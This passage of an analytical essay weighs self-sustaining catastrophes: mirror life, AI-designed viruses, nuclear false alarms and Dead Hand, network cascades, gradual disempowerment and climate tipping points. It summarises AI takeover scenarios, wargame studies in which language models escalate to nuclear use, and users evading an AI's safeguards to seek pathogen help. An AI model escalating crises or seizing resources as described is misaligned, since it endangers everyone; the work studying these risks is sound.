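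The published warnings agree, but they are also not fully independent of one another. David Relman, who co-wrote the Carnegie commentary, and Matthew Nicotra, who worked on the RAND strategy, both co-wrote the *Science* article, which has 38 authors. A 2025 examination by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety is a better check, and according to Cuéllar and colleagues, it supported the main findings. Still, every assessment so far relies on reasoning from natural bacteria and mirror molecules, because there is no mirror bacterium to study.

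### Policy on mirror life in 2026

At the end of 2026, mirror life does not exist. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to 30 years. Cuéllar and colleagues had estimated at least ten years, but thought that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, could shorten this.

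It is not entirely clear who would make that effort. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no researchers trying to create mirror bacteria, and several who once had that goal had given it up. Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell. Kalra and colleagues also expect that some scientists might go ahead because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk. A government might also mistake mirror life for a weapon it could control.

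RAND's July strategy calls for the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so. It recommends working with other scientific powers, especially China, on shared risk assessments and early rules. It also warns that secrecy could lead each side to suspect the other and start a race. This approach is sensible for an organism that would threaten its makers as much as anyone, but it depends on governments believing the threat is real.

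Much of the scientific disagreement is about how much research to restrict. Philip Dawson told the National Academies workshop that mirror molecules offer large benefits and few risks. They might make useful drugs, for example, because the body breaks them down slowly. A ban on all mirror biology would prevent those benefits, but a ban limited to mirror bacteria probably would not, because chemists can make the molecules without a living cell.

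Research that lies between the two is harder to judge. Andrew Ellington suggested that creating a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, might be a red line. James Smith, of the non-profit that asked for the workshop, wanted clear milestones at which researchers would pause to weigh the evidence. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Her objection is reasonable against a total ban on the field, but weaker against a ban on making the final organism, which has few known benefits and could do irreversible harm.

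### What AI adds to the biological risk

Even without inventing mirror life, AI could hasten its first release by speeding up ordinary research, helping someone with less training, or designing something that people would not have thought of. In August 2026, researchers announced that AI had designed viruses that replicate in the laboratory. Gallagher (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence used to design brand new viruses*, reported that the 16 viruses had the first whole genomes successfully designed by AI. They infect bacteria and pose no threat to people.

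Such viruses might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* that some scientists feared misuse of the same technology. Pappas found in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research was moving faster than the rules governing it. The viruses show that an AI can design a working replicator. Designing a pathogen that spreads among people, or a whole bacterium, ordinary or mirror-image, would be much harder, and the viruses don't show that an AI could do it.

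Some people appear to want help with dangerous biology. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid their countries while asking its AI, Claude, for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are evidence of intent, but they don't show much about whether the users could have succeeded. Even with a design, someone would still have to make the pathogen or toxin in a laboratory.

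For a replicator that could not be recalled, the defences that act before its release matter most. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* mentions two places to intervene before a release, the AI models themselves and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, as well as surveillance for outbreaks. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for building several layers of defence while there is still time.

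### Single releases in AI threat models

Most published scenarios for AI catastrophe do not depend on a single release. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which all or almost all humans die into five categories, according to who, if anyone, intended to kill, and gives an example of each. These examples group differently when sorted by what keeps the killing going.

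| Who intends to kill | What happens in the example | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy and farmland, and people starve | Continued activity by the machines |
| States | Automated drone forces escalate into a world war | Continued fighting by the drones |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens | Replication |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse attacks in simulations and then carry them out | Not specified |
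| AI | AI systems win a war and later use the biosphere as raw material | Continued action by the AI systems |

Only the robotics company's attack clearly relies on replication. The company keeps a vaccine for its own staff and hopes to bargain with it, but the bargaining fails and most people die over the following months. Shutting down the company's computers after the attack could not prevent these deaths. But the company's drones release the pathogens all over the world, so even this example involves many releases, and some people survive.

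Sienicki and Sienicki accept that one brief action by an AI could have lasting consequences. They say an AI could become more dangerous if it runs for a long time, adapts and plans against opposition, but they do not think serious harm requires any of this. An AI could make an error with large effects without outwitting anybody.

Anyone who claims that a single release would cause extinction has to explain separately why it would spread, why attempts to stop it would fail and why nobody would survive. The probability of extinction from a catastrophe is the probability that the catastrophe happens multiplied by the probability that humanity would not survive it. Both could plausibly be higher for mirror bacteria than for an ordinary pathogen, since mirror bacteria might persist outside human hosts and destroy food supplies, but there are no good estimates of either probability.

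### How a release can fizzle

A replicator with R above 1 can still die out by luck, and simple models give the odds. Let q be the chance that a chain starting from one case ends this way. The chain ends only if the first case causes no others, or if every case it causes starts a chain that also ends. In a standard model, the number of new cases follows a geometric distribution with an average of R. (This is what happens if each case spreads the infection at a constant rate for a random length of time, with recovery equally likely at every moment.) The condition is then:

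q = 1 / (1 + R − Rq)

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/R. When R is above 1, the second gives the probability of dying out, so at R = 2 half of all single introductions die out. The one-in-five figure for an average of two came from a model with less variation between cases. In that model, about 14 percent of cases infect nobody, compared with a third in the geometric model.

A single introduction may die out by chance, but repeated introductions are less likely to all fail. At R = 2, ten independent introductions have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all failing. An outbreak that has reached ten active cases has the same chance of dying out, so after the very beginning, something has to bring R down. If R is only 1.1, however, a single introduction fails 91 percent of the time, and ten all fail about 39 percent of the time.

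These calculations assume that R is known, but R for mirror bacteria is unknown. Suppose it is equally likely that R is below 1, meaning the bacteria could not sustain themselves in nature, or that R is 2. The chance that ten releases all fail would then be slightly more than half. Repeated releases can overcome bad luck, but they do not help if the bacteria cannot find enough to eat. Uncertainty about food and predators therefore matters far more to the overall risk than the randomness of any one release.

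As a disease spreads, R falls because immunity grows, but also because people who hear about the outbreak avoid each other. The pathogen may change too. A disease that at first kills close to 100 percent of those infected can become much milder without anyone intervening, as myxoma virus did in wild rabbits. Less lethal strains became common because the rabbits they infected lived longer and had more time to pass the virus on. The rabbits also evolved resistance.

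These checks might be weak against mirror bacteria. If the bacteria lived mainly in soil and water, they could survive without the animals they killed, so there would be little evolutionary pressure to become milder. Avoiding other people would not help much either. The bacteria would eventually run short of food or space, but perhaps only after doing enormous damage.

### Persistence as a design choice

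Whether a released replicator persists can depend on its design. The clearest example is a gene drive, a piece of DNA that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes.

In the simplest self-sustaining design, the drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome whenever an animal inherits it from only one parent. If copying always works, mating is random, and the drive does no harm, its share of the population almost doubles each generation at first. Starting from 1 percent, it passes 99 percent in nine generations. That could take less than a year in mosquitoes but more than two centuries in humans, so a gene drive would be a very slow way to attack people directly. Real drives also face resistance because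 some animals evolve versions of the target gene that the drive cannot copy itself into.

Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues proposed a gene drive that fades out. They split the drive into a chain of parts in which each part helps the next one spread, but nothing helps the first. The first part passes to only half of an animal's offspring, like an ordinary gene, so it becomes rarer over time if it harms the animals even slightly. The second part then loses its help and declines too, followed by each later part in turn. The change can spread locally for a while, but it needs further releases to continue.

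Participants in the workshop raised a similar idea of making artificial cells depend on nutrients available only in a laboratory. That would reduce the danger from an accidental escape, provided the cells could not evolve a way around it. It would not protect against someone who wanted the cells to persist, because that person could leave the safeguard out.

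## The view that institutions and machines can carry a crisis without anyone steering it

On the third view, society can keep a catastrophe going after the AI that started it is gone, even if nobody wants the overall result. An army under attack fires back, a power station that loses its control signals shuts down, and a company whose rivals are cutting costs cuts its own.

A war continues only while people keep fighting it, but those people can be ones who had nothing to do with starting it. If an AI's bad advice started a war, switching off the AI would not end it, just as it would not end an epidemic. Unlike with an epidemic, governments could agree to a ceasefire, so stopping the war means interrupting human decisions. In some versions of this view, there is no single AI whose shutdown would matter at any stage.

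### From a false alarm to a nuclear exchange

Suppose an early-warning system, or an AI that interprets its data, wrongly reports a missile attack. Officers pass the warning to leaders, who have a few minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles before the enemy's arrive. If they launch, the other side detects a real attack and fires back. By then, finding the original error no longer helps, because both sides have launched real missiles.

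*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains interviews with Cold War planners, including a 1992 interview in which Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, described the timing of a response to a missile attack. Soviet satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but radar confirmed the attack only about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, which left nearly all of those 14 minutes for people to think.

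People have used that time well so far. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, waited for confirmation, but none came. In 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway set off an alert that reached President Yeltsin. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, the Russian system began its countdown to a launch decision for the first time, but the crisis ended after about eight minutes.

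It also helps when people can check a warning in more than one way. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how duty officers at several American command centres had two sets of displays, one with data directly from some of the sensors and the other with an analysis by NORAD, the North American air defence command. An AI that merged these sources into one assessment could remove that check if every centre relied on it. It could also catch errors that tired officers miss, so the effect depends on whether it replaces one of the displays or is added to them.

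### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still shape the assessments and options those humans see, so it matters what the models tend to recommend.

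In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. Each then picked a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

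At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. When one side made a nuclear move, including a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit.

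Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. The simulation imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only that player knew about the change. Payne's main text attributes two of the three wars to this rule, although some footnotes describe those two as GPT-5.2's own choices.

The game's design encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, one side's leader had a risk-tolerant personality, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The models stayed in charge throughout, so the experiment is evidence about how an AI might start or worsen a nuclear crisis, but not about whether people would continue the war after someone removed the AI.

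Jensen and colleagues asked models for one decision at a time and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of its answers, but none chose to use them in more than 1.9 percent.

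The two results are closer than they look, because a crisis contains many decisions. Payne's players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 1.9 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the scenarios and from feedback, since each of Payne's players was reacting to a rival that was also escalating.

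The models were also inconsistent. In the escalation scenarios, all five runs of a question gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. In an earlier wargame described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models had escalated suddenly and with no predictable pattern. An official who consulted such a model twice might get two different recommendations, which is a reason not to rely on either.

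### Perimeter, a system built to act after its makers are dead

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Its answer was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a radio bunker that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. This switches the system on.
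2. Equipment there checks whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear explosions have occurred nearby.
3. If both have happened, the system puts together a launch order and transmits it to special command rockets.
4. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the order, and the missiles fire without any help from local crews.

The Soviets tested the system in November 1984. A command rocket relayed the launch order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. Blair writes that a small team had to be present for some mechanical steps, but everything else was automatic.

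Witnesses disagree about how automatic the system was. Korobushin said that nobody needed to push a button. But in *Interview with Viktor M Surikov*, from the same collection, Surikov, a missile engineer who helped design the automatic trigger, said that the military leadership rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it "was never realized". Both accounts could be partly right if the Soviets built the command rockets but left the last decision to a person. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises a 2009 Wired article that describes such an arrangement, with launch authority passing to one man in a bunker.

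Unlike an epidemic, Perimeter stops once it has fired the remaining missiles. Its designers made a decision in advance for machines or junior officers to carry out. The United States did something similar with less machinery. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

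Such a system can also calm a crisis. Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, argued that it gave leaders a reason to wait after a warning of attack, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and they died. Korobushin said it was normally off, so a person had to switch it on. However, RAND lists three routes to an unintended nuclear war: a false alarm in an early-warning system, the escalation of a conventional war near Russia, and a false indication of attack from Dead Hand itself.

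### Whether people would stop a nuclear war

Soviet plans assumed that neither government would stop after a few nuclear weapons had exploded, even though both would have an overwhelming reason to. Korobushin said that Soviet forces would have answered any American nuclear use, however limited, with full force. In another interview that Hines and colleagues collected, General Gelii Batenin recalled that Nikolai Ogarkov, who led the general staff, thought limited use would almost certainly become massive.

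These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. Batenin said that Ogarkov did not want NATO to believe the Soviet Union might fight a limited nuclear war, because that belief would make one more likely. A government that wants to deter any nuclear attack has reason to promise an all-out response even if it would hesitate to carry it out. Batenin also said that Ogarkov's deputy was more open to limited strikes.

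Nobody has tested any of this, since no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. The false alarms show that people can stop before the first launch, but they are weaker evidence of how leaders would act after losing a city, when they may be unable to reach their own forces or the enemy. Even an all-out exchange would probably leave survivors, as the RAND study of extinction concluded.

Leaders would be more likely to stop in time if they had longer to decide. Blair wanted both countries to take their forces off alert and store warheads apart from missiles. Smaller steps might achieve little. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argued that cutting each side to about 500 warheads on high alert would not reduce the danger from false alarms, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

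### Failures that spread between networks

Power stations need communications equipment to control them, and that equipment needs electricity. If an AI attacked or mismanaged either the power network or the communications network, the damage could spread to the other and back again.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled this with two networks of equal size in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). Links within each network are random, and each node depends on exactly one partner in the other network. The cascade starts when some nodes fail, which makes their partners fail too. Any node that is then cut off from the main cluster of its own network also fails, and so does its partner. That may cut off more nodes in the partner's network, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

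Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links each node had to begin with, and P the share still working at the end. If both networks have the same k, the result is:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. It is squared because the node and its partner both need such a link. For a single network, the formula is the same but without the square.

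That square makes the collapse sudden. Suppose k is 4 and only 1 percent of nodes are working. In a single network, about 4 percent of nodes have a link to a working node, so the working cluster can hold together. But only about 0.15 percent have such links in both networks, so a small cluster cannot survive in the coupled system. The system either keeps a large working cluster or loses everything.

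| Share of nodes removed at the start (k = 4) | Still working, single network | Still working, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 59 percent | 46 percent |
| 39 percent | 54 percent | None |

The coupled networks break up completely once 38.6 percent of nodes are lost, while a single network would not do so until 75 percent were gone. Just below the coupled networks' threshold, almost a third of the nodes still work after the failures stop spreading. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few nodes with very many links, which protects a single network against random failures, makes coupled networks more fragile, because a well-connected node can depend on a poorly connected partner and fail with it.

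The model helps explain why engineers who test the power grid and the phone network separately may overestimate how robust the two are together. It does not predict how a real grid would fail, because it leaves out the way power lines overload when others go down and assumes that grids are wired at random. A power station may have several communication links and a backup battery, and a region cut off from the main grid can sometimes run on its own generators.

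More importantly for this view, the model does not include repair. A node that fails stays failed, so the collapse is permanent by assumption. A paper with almost the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), applies the idea to Italy's nationwide blackout of September 2003. It links each communication server to the geographically nearest power station, and in its example the failure of one station blacks out more than half the system. In the actual blackout, engineers restored power across Italy within about a day.

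Connecting networks more closely creates more ways for a failure to spread, but it also gives operators more ways to stop it. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (2014) points out that operators need communications to watch the grid and respond quickly when part of it fails. They can, for example, disconnect some customers before the remaining lines overload.

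A blackout could still outlast its trigger if it disabled the means of repair. Crews need fuel, phones, spare parts and food, all of which become harder to get as an outage goes on. If equipment broke down faster than crews could fix it, the blackout would sustain itself. This is most plausible when damage is widespread and outside help is unavailable, as it might be after a nuclear war. Experience strongly suggests that an ordinary blackout, even a national one, would not sustain itself this way.

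### Harm that builds up slowly

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable AI, from an accumulative one, in which AI contributes to many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms interact and gradually weaken society, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In the image of the ball and the valleys, each harm makes the valley shallower, until a small push can move the ball out of it.

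But societies also repair damage, and accumulation does not always end in collapse. Suppose new harms add 10 units of damage a year, and people repair a fifth of all existing damage each year. The total rises until it levels off at 50 units, where repairs match the additions. If people repaired only a tenth, it would level off at 100. With new harms arriving at a constant rate, damage keeps growing only if it also weakens repair, for instance by destroying trust in the courts or news media that people use to find and correct problems. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes interactions of this kind, but it is a conceptual argument, and nobody has measured how close any society is to the point where damage would keep growing.

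*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow process that needs no final shock. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most human work more cheaply, those institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes would reinforce each other. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that no longer needed workers' taxes would have less reason to resist.

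Competition could keep a crisis going even if everyone disliked the result. Imagine 100 companies, each of which gains 2 units by replacing its staff with AI, whatever the others do. Each replacement also costs every company 0.05 units, perhaps because fewer people can afford to buy things. If only one company switches, it gains a net 1.95 units. If all 100 switch, each ends up 3 units worse off. But if one company then goes back to human staff while the others keep using AI, its loss grows to 4.95 units.

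Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe similar pressures on the environment in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. If AI makes an activity cheaper, people may do more of it and use up the savings. Once companies have built their operations around AI, changing course becomes expensive. The evidence comes from a literature review and six interviews, which the paper presents as illustrations. This evidence makes the mechanisms plausible but doesn't show how common or strong they are.

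Slow change leaves time to respond. Voters can elect different governments, and governments can tax AI companies or require human control of important decisions. Countries have escaped this kind of trap before, for example by agreeing to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People could also use AI to notice what is happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the process may weaken the institutions people would use to reverse it. Governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial precedent. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them.

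Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between transferring authority to AI, losing human influence, and losing any realistic way to regain that influence. People who delegate a decision may still be able to overrule or replace the AI, so dependence on AI is not enough to establish permanent disempowerment.

If people lost those options everywhere, it would be hard to say which AI to switch off. Shutting down one company's systems would mostly send its customers to a rival, and shutting down every system would stop services people had come to depend on. A rule that bound all the competitors could change the direction, but people would have to adopt it while they still had enough influence to enforce it.

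## Do self-sustaining processes run to completion? Evidence from the climate

Scientists know much more about large changes in the climate than about mirror bacteria spreading through the soil or every government on Earth losing control of its economy for good, neither of which anyone has seen. Ice cores, measurements of ocean currents and models that simulate thousands of years give them some evidence about whether a self-sustaining process continues until nothing is left or stops partway.

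### What counts as a tipping element

Lenton, Held and colleagues (2008), in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*, introduced the term tipping element and defined a tipping point as the level of pressure at which a very small extra push makes a large difference to a system's future. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, give the definition in symbols:

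|F(ρ ≥ ρc + δρ | T) − F(ρc | T)| ≥ F̂ > 0

Here ρ is the pressure on the system, such as global warming, and F is a feature of the system, such as the volume of an ice sheet. The system has a tipping point if a tiny extra push δρ beyond the threshold ρc changes F by at least F̂ within the time T. F̂ is whatever amount researchers consider significant. The formula doesn't require the change to be fast, permanent or complete.

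The choice of T matters a great deal. Lenton and colleagues looked about 1,000 years ahead. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues extended this to about 10,000 years, long enough to include ice sheets that take millennia to melt.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues also required the change to sustain itself, and Arctic summer sea ice does not meet this condition. Dark water absorbs more sunlight than ice, so melting leads to more melting. But the Arctic also loses more heat as the ice shrinks, and the ice loss would stop if global warming stopped. They call this a threshold-free feedback. It corresponds to a g below 1, where feedback enlarges a change but cannot keep it going.

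### Four feedbacks

In 2022, Armstrong McKay's team estimated the warming at which each element would tip and how long the change would take. Several of the same researchers updated the estimates in *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*. The planet has warmed by about 1.4 °C since pre-industrial times.

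| Element | Threshold, 2022 estimate and range | Time to complete, 2022 estimate and range | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C (1.4 to 8) | 50 years (15 to 300) | No single threshold, because the path of warming matters |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8 to 3) | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) | Range widened to 0.8 to 3.4 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1 to 3) | 2,000 years (500 to 13,000) | 1 °C may not be safe; 0.5 °C suggested as a precaution |
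| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2 to 6), without deforestation | 100 years (50 to 200) | Lower end cut to 1.5 °C |

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. The current helps to sustain itself because the salt it brings north makes the water there denser, which helps the water sink as it cools. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, the northern surface water becomes fresher and lighter, less of it sinks, and the circulation weakens further.

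*Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) describes how the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapses in current models. The main trigger is warmer air over the northern Atlantic, and meltwater from Greenland contributes. Surface water stops mixing with the deep ocean within 20 to 30 years. Dense water already at depth then keeps the circulation going for roughly another 50 years. The circulation shuts down only if deep mixing stops everywhere, including in the Nordic Seas.

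When modellers extended their climate simulations to 2300, the AMOC shut down in every model that used the highest-emission scenario, and in at least one model for each of the other scenarios. Many researchers had thought for years that climate models made the AMOC too stable, but Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks ask whether the models now make it too unstable. Direct measurements from 2005 to 2023 show no significant trend, and some models warm too much in response to carbon dioxide. They don't conclude that the models are probably wrong. Nineteen years of measurements are a short record for a process that takes 50 to 100 years, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence either way.

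The speed of warming may matter as well as the amount. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) reports that the circulation collapsed in a model when forcing changed fast enough, even though neither carbon dioxide nor temperature crossed a threshold. This makes it hard to name a safe level of warming for the AMOC.

The surface of the Greenland ice sheet is cold partly because it is high. Air gets roughly 6 °C warmer with each kilometre closer to sea level. If melting lowers the surface by 100 metres, the air around it is about 0.6 °C warmer, so the ice melts faster and the surface drops further. Snowfall builds the surface up again, but beyond the threshold it can't keep pace with the melting, even if the planet stops warming.

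A complete collapse of the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by about 7 metres. That averages 0.7 millimetres a year if the collapse takes 10,000 years, and 7 millimetres a year if it takes 1,000, the fastest case. Today the sea is rising by a little over 4 millimetres a year from all sources. Greenland's ice probably collapsed during a long warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the world was at most about 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. However, in one model that coupled the ice sheet to the atmosphere, there was no threshold for total collapse, although some of the loss was irreversible.

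Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground far below sea level, and in places that ground slopes down towards the interior. The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the ground and begins to float. When warm seawater melts the ice there, the line moves inland onto deeper ground, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows into the sea faster, which thins the sheet and moves the line inland again. The retreat stops when the line reaches a rise in the ground.

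Some of this retreat may already be unstoppable. In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues noted that the grounding line of Thwaites Glacier was about 30 kilometres from a ridge under the ice and retreating by about a kilometre a year. But model results differ on whether this part of Antarctica has passed a tipping point. Researchers also disagree about a second mechanism, in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. Recent work with three ice-sheet models suggests that West Antarctica is less vulnerable to this kind of collapse than scientists had feared.

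Trees in the Amazon draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and the wind carries it to other parts of the forest, where it falls again as rain. The forest recycles about a third of the basin's rainfall this way, and up to 70 percent in some places. When trees die, the forest downwind gets less rain, so more trees die. Fire adds a second feedback, because thinner forest lets in grass and dry air, which help fires spread.

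Deforestation makes the Amazon's threshold particularly uncertain. In one set of simulations, the threshold for large-scale dieback was 3.7 to 4.0 °C of warming with no deforestation, but 1.5 to 1.9 °C if people cleared 22 to 28 percent of the forest. In a simulation that modeled storms in more detail, rainfall depended less on the trees, though that simulation was short. In 2025, Armstrong McKay and colleagues had high confidence that local patches of the Amazon can tip, medium confidence for whole regions and low confidence for the forest as a whole. They had high confidence for both ice sheets and medium confidence for the AMOC. These ratings describe whether a system can tip under plausible future conditions, not how likely it is to tip.

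### The claim that coral reefs have already tipped

According to the University of Exeter report, warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point. Corals depend on algae that live inside them. Corals expel these algae in very warm water, and die if the heat lasts too long or returns too soon. Other algae can then take over the reef and keep corals from growing back, even if the water cools.

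By April 2025, a global bleaching event had exposed 84 percent of the world's reefs to bleaching-level heat. Bleached corals can recover, so the share that died could be lower, and no final death toll was available when the figure was published. From 2009 to 2018, a period that included two earlier global bleaching events, the world lost about 14 percent of its coral.

The claim also depends on which threshold one uses. In 2022, the best estimate for reefs was 1.5 °C, which the world had not reached when the 2025 report appeared. The report used a central estimate of 1.2 °C, with a range of 1 to 1.5 °C.

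Some research suggests that projections of coral loss are too pessimistic. One review found that scientists disproportionately cite methods that predict greater damage, which are generally simpler. Laboratory tests indicate that many Indo-Pacific corals could pass on enough heat tolerance to adapt to the warming allowed by the Paris Agreement. Armstrong McKay's team replies that nobody has confirmed this on real reefs, where corals also face pollution and overfishing. That is a fair reply, but how much coral will survive remains uncertain. The evidence that reefs are in serious trouble is much stronger than the evidence for any exact threshold.

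Reefs also tip differently from an ice sheet. Many reefs collapse together because the same heatwave reaches them all, not because one dead reef heats the water around the next. A cooler or better-protected reef can therefore survive while others die.

### Why a self-sustaining change can stop

The simplest equation for a tipping point is the fold:

dx/dt = μ + x²

Here x is the state of the system and μ is the pressure on it. When μ is below zero, the system has two equilibria. At μ = −0.25, for example, they are at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. The lower one is stable, so x returns to it after a small disturbance. The upper one is unstable, and if x goes above it, x keeps growing. As μ rises, the two equilibria move closer together, and they meet at μ = 0. When μ is above zero, the system has no equilibria, and x grows without limit wherever it starts.

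The equation describes a system only near its threshold, so its prediction that x reaches infinity in a finite time can't be taken literally. A real ice sheet eventually runs out of ice or retreats to higher ground.

The equation with two valleys that Bdolach and colleagues use for each tipping element includes such a limit. Let y be the distance of x from the point where the left-hand valley vanishes. With τ set to 1, the equation becomes:

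dy/dt = (c − 0.385) + 1.73y² − y³

The first two terms are a fold, with c − 0.385 as the pressure. The last term hardly matters while y is small, but as y grows it eventually cancels the other two and stops the change. If c is just above 0.385, x goes from about −0.58 to about 1.15 and stays there.

A system with two stable states has a second fold, where the new state disappears. The two folds lie at different pressures, so the system shows hysteresis. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* notes that returning the pressure to its pre-industrial level will often not reverse the change. The best estimate is that Greenland's ice sheet starts to collapse at 1.5 °C of warming, but evidence from models and past climates suggests that ice would fully cover the island again only if warming fell below about 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

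### Partial collapse

Real systems can have more than two stable states. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes simulations in which Greenland's ice sheet can lose only its northern or only its southern part and then stabilize. The south is closer to melting but also gets far more snow, so either part can melt first. Antarctica would probably lose its ice in steps too, as each region passed its own threshold. The Amazon might become a patchwork of forest and savanna.

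The AMOC can also collapse partway. In a simple model that Lohmann discusses, the current can stop flowing to one part of the northern Atlantic while it continues to flow to another. Even after the shutdowns that Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks describe, a weaker, shallower circulation remains. This weaker state can last for centuries, but it is not clear whether it is permanent or the circulation eventually recovers.

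A partial collapse can still be severe. The remaining Atlantic current would no longer carry heat to the far north, so the effect on Europe would be the same as if the whole circulation had stopped. Because there are intermediate states, some damage could also begin before the threshold for total collapse. In one model, once southern Greenland had lost enough ice to raise sea level by 0.4 metres, the ice could fully regrow only if greenhouse gases fell below pre-industrial levels, and regrowth took tens of thousands of years.

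### How one collapse affects another

When one part of the climate system tips, it can push others towards their thresholds or away from them. Of the 20 interactions that Armstrong McKay and colleagues assessed in 2025, 15 are destabilising, four are stabilising and one is unclear. Nine of the 20 involve the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC).

Meltwater from Greenland weakens the AMOC, but a weaker AMOC brings less heat north, which slows the melting. An AMOC collapse would probably bring less rain to the northern Amazon and more to the southern Amazon. The extra rain there would probably not offset the drying from global warming.

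Fang and colleagues list three kinds of cascade. In a domino cascade, the collapse of one element is enough to tip a second. In a two-phase cascade, the first collapse moves the second element closer to its threshold, but the second tips only if outside pressure rises further. In a joint cascade, the elements tip together. Domino cascades are the most worrying kind for threat modeling because they continue without any increase in outside pressure.

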